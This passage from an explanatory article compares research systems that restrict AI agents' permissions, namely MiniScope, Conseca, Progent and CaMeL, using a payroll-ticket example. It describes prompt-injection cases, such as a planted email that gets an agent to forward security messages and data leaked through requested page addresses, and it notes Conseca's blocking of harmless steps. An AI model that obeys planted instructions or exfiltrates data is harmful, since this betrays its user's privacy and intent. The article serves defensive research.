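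The broker blocked all four attacks, withstood 11 more aimed at its design, and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 in the simple system. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second. As the researchers expected, one further attack worked, in which an attacker who can pass as the agent that holds a token uses that token.

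The fall from 8,100 actions to 1.5 follows almost directly from the set-up, because each scenario specified the one or two actions the sub-agent needed and the broker enforced that specification. This is good evidence that software can hold an agent to a narrow grant with little overhead. But the tests included no live model or real tasks, so they don't show whether anyone can work out the right grant. An attacker could also still misuse the actions the sub-agent was allowed to perform.

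### Working out what a task needs

MiniScope starts from the scopes that services already offer. It reads each service's public documentation to find which scopes permit which methods, the individual operations that a program can request. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver, a program for optimisation problems, looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

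**minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), so that the chosen scopes cover every planned call**

Here x(s) is 1 if the agent gets scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Suppose a task needs to read events and list calendars. One scope allows reading events and permits five methods in total, a second allows listing calendars and permits four other methods, and a third allows both calls and permits six. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give the agent nine methods, while the third scope alone would give it six. Such choices are common. Google Calendar offers a choice of scope for 24 of its 37 methods.

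If the agent needs a new scope, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it once, for the current session or always, or to refuse it. The agent receives a session token, never the user's real credentials. MiniScope replaces the token with those credentials after checking each call.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications. When leading commercial models chose the scopes instead, they found the best answer for 70 to 83 per cent of requests, and open-source models did so for 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure attack success or how many tasks the limits prevented. They also applied the solver to ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors and found six with more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 methods when its features needed 32.

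A scope for sending mail normally covers every recipient, so MiniScope can't stop an agent that is allowed to email Maria's team from emailing a stranger. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system developed at Google that can limit recipients. For each task, a language model writes a policy, which ordinary code then enforces. The model works from the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, so hostile text in them can't influence the policy. If Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might let it send mail only from her address, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject, and forbid it to delete mail.

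Tsai and Bagdasarian tested agents on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. An unrestricted agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks, and one with Conseca averaged 12.0. An agent that couldn't write anything completed none, because every task involved writing. Conseca sometimes blocked harmless steps, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent failed to find another way.

The security test was much smaller. It used one planted email, which is not enough to estimate an attack success rate. The email asked for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its task was only to categorise mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

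Progent also has a model write rules about tools and their arguments, but it lets the rules change as the agent gets new information. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's to-do email. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. If one task is to post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, the model can propose also letting the agent read recent mail and post a message.

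A second program, called an SMT solver, compares the old and new rules logically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. Any other change needs approval. Even if a hostile email persuades the model to propose a rule for sending the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects the expansion.

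Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks and attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. The table compares their results with those for the other two systems.

| System | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Conseca | One attack email, which worked | Blocked except where the task allowed forwarding | 14.0 of 20 fell to 12.0 |
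| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change, according to its authors |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change, according to its authors |

In the main Progent tests, a simulated user approved every expansion, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The results therefore measure how well the model writes rules, not how much the formal guarantee adds. The first set of rules, written before the agent read any outside text, already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. Attack success fell to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the rules.

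The agent in the AgentDojo test could also use all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the test provides little evidence about limiting what an agent reads. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, which Progent isn't designed to stop. Their agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent, and 0.5 per cent with it.

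*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen them. The solver addresses the second objection only if somebody reviews the expansions it finds, and it can't check whether the original rules were correct.

### From a request to a set of permissions

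Suppose Maria selects 12 payroll tickets at 10:00 and tells an agent, "Triage these tickets and send a summary." Before the agent reads any of them, a system like Conseca or Progent could translate her request into permissions such as these:

| Maria's words | Permitted operation | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| "These tickets" | Read tickets | The 12 she selected |
| "Triage" | Set priority and category | The same 12 tickets |
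| "Send a summary" | Send an email | One message, to the payroll team's address only |
| Nothing about time | All of the above | 10:00 to 11:00 |

The agent couldn't open the salary spreadsheet, delete a ticket or write to a stranger. But Maria never mentioned the payroll team or a deadline, so the system has guessed both, and she may have wanted the summary herself. "Triage" is also vague, since in some offices it includes closing duplicates or assigning tickets to colleagues. The agent will stop halfway if the system interprets the word too narrowly, and may close a ticket that somebody still needs if the interpretation is too broad. Asking Maria one question before the agent starts would resolve most of these uncertainties.

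The system must also limit which sources it uses to fill in missing details. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between identifying a permitted recipient and adding a new one. The system can get the payroll team's address from the company directory, but it must not add Bob to the permitted recipients on the basis of a ticket, however reasonable the request sounds.

The rule for the address can be wrong too. Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policy searches for "@work.com" in the recipient's address. A search like that would also accept an address ending in "@work.com.example", which could belong to anybody.

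Even a correct policy can lose its limits when the system turns it into a web token. If the mail service has a scope for sending mail but none for writing to a particular address, the agent's token will permit messages to anyone. The mail service would validate the token correctly and deliver the payroll summary to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between two sets:

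**effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy allows**

To meet it, a program between the agent and the mail service could hold the token and check each recipient. Progent's rules can check recipients because they cover a tool's arguments. They don't cover the time or the number of messages, so the system would also need a token that expires at 11:00 and a counter that blocks further emails after the first.

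A tool may also do more than its name suggests. If the ticket system emails an employee's manager whenever a ticket becomes urgent, an agent allowed to set priorities can also trigger those emails. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of everything it can read, change or send, so that software could compare the description with the policy before each call. Somebody would have to update the description whenever the tool changed.

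The agent is also limited to one message. Suppose it sends the summary at 10:58 and the mail service doesn't reply. The agent can't tell whether the message went out. If it tries again, the team may get two summaries, and if it doesn't, they may get none. Ordinary programs give both attempts the same identifier so that the service can ignore a duplicate. But an agent might reword the summary or use a different tool the second time, so the service might not recognise the repeat.

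### Where narrow permissions fall short

The hardest part is predicting which rights a task needs. Ticket 7 may refer to an older ticket that Maria didn't select, and the agent can't find the reference until it reads ticket 7. Conseca's policy model isn't given text that could be hostile, which protects it from manipulation but also means its policies can't account for what that text will require. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit for requests such as carrying out the tasks in a manager's email.

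People who write tools for agents also give those tools more privileges than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and found excessive privileges in 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting rights in stages. The agent explores within narrow limits, then chooses a plan that fits the rights it has, and requests more only if no such plan exists. The choice of plan matters as much as the permissions. If the agent proposes uploading Maria's tickets to an outside analysis service, a solver like MiniScope's can find the fewest rights that plan needs, but it won't identify the option of summarising the tickets locally instead.

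A task may not have a single smallest set of rights. One plan might need to read a confidential folder, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose between such alternatives, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. The formula counts methods, so it gives reading a label the same weight as deleting a message, though developers can substitute a different formula.

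An agent may stop needing some of its rights partway through a task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. Once the agent has sorted the tickets, for example, it no longer needs permission to change them. Progent can remove that permission without asking for approval, since removing it only narrows the rules.

Systems that handle uncertainty by asking the user have a different problem, because people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on the user's habits. Zhu and colleagues chose fairly broad permissions because they feared that more detailed ones would overwhelm people. The simulation estimated how often people would see a prompt but did not test how carefully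 they would read it.

The main reply is to ask less often and to make each question more useful. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that belong to one decision, reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and showing the user what extra access a request involves and whether the agent could manage with less. Progent's attack rates were low even with a user who approved everything, which suggests that careful rules can protect people who don't read the prompts. The zero attack rate with human review is less reassuring, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would recognise a malicious address and never allow unrestricted payments.

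Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. One email to a colleague is fine, but a thousand would flood their inbox, and Conseca checks each email separately. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting such combined effects is one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

Noyan proposes forbidding certain combinations of permissions, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for dangerous combinations across several agents before a company deploys them. Other systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey record an agent's actions and check each new action against that history. A company could, for example, forbid an agent that has opened a payroll ticket from writing to outsiders for the rest of the session. These methods work only if somebody has thought of the combination and the monitor detects every relevant action.

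The most important combination to restrict is access to private data plus any way to send data out, including ways that aren't obvious. In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, data left when the employee's browser displayed an answer. An agent that is only allowed to read web pages can also leak data, for example by including a salary in the address of a page it requests from an attacker's site. Read-only access therefore protects an agent's user less than the write-restricted token protects a Windows system, where the main concern was unwanted changes.

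Progent checks tool calls, so it can stop the agent from requesting that page but not from putting private data in the text of its answer. Some research systems, such as CaMeL, track the data itself. CaMeL separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, records where each value came from, and checks that record before a tool call. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how many tasks the agent completes.

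As a simpler precaution, Maria could give the agent no access to mail or the web. It would read the tickets and write a draft, which she would check and send herself.
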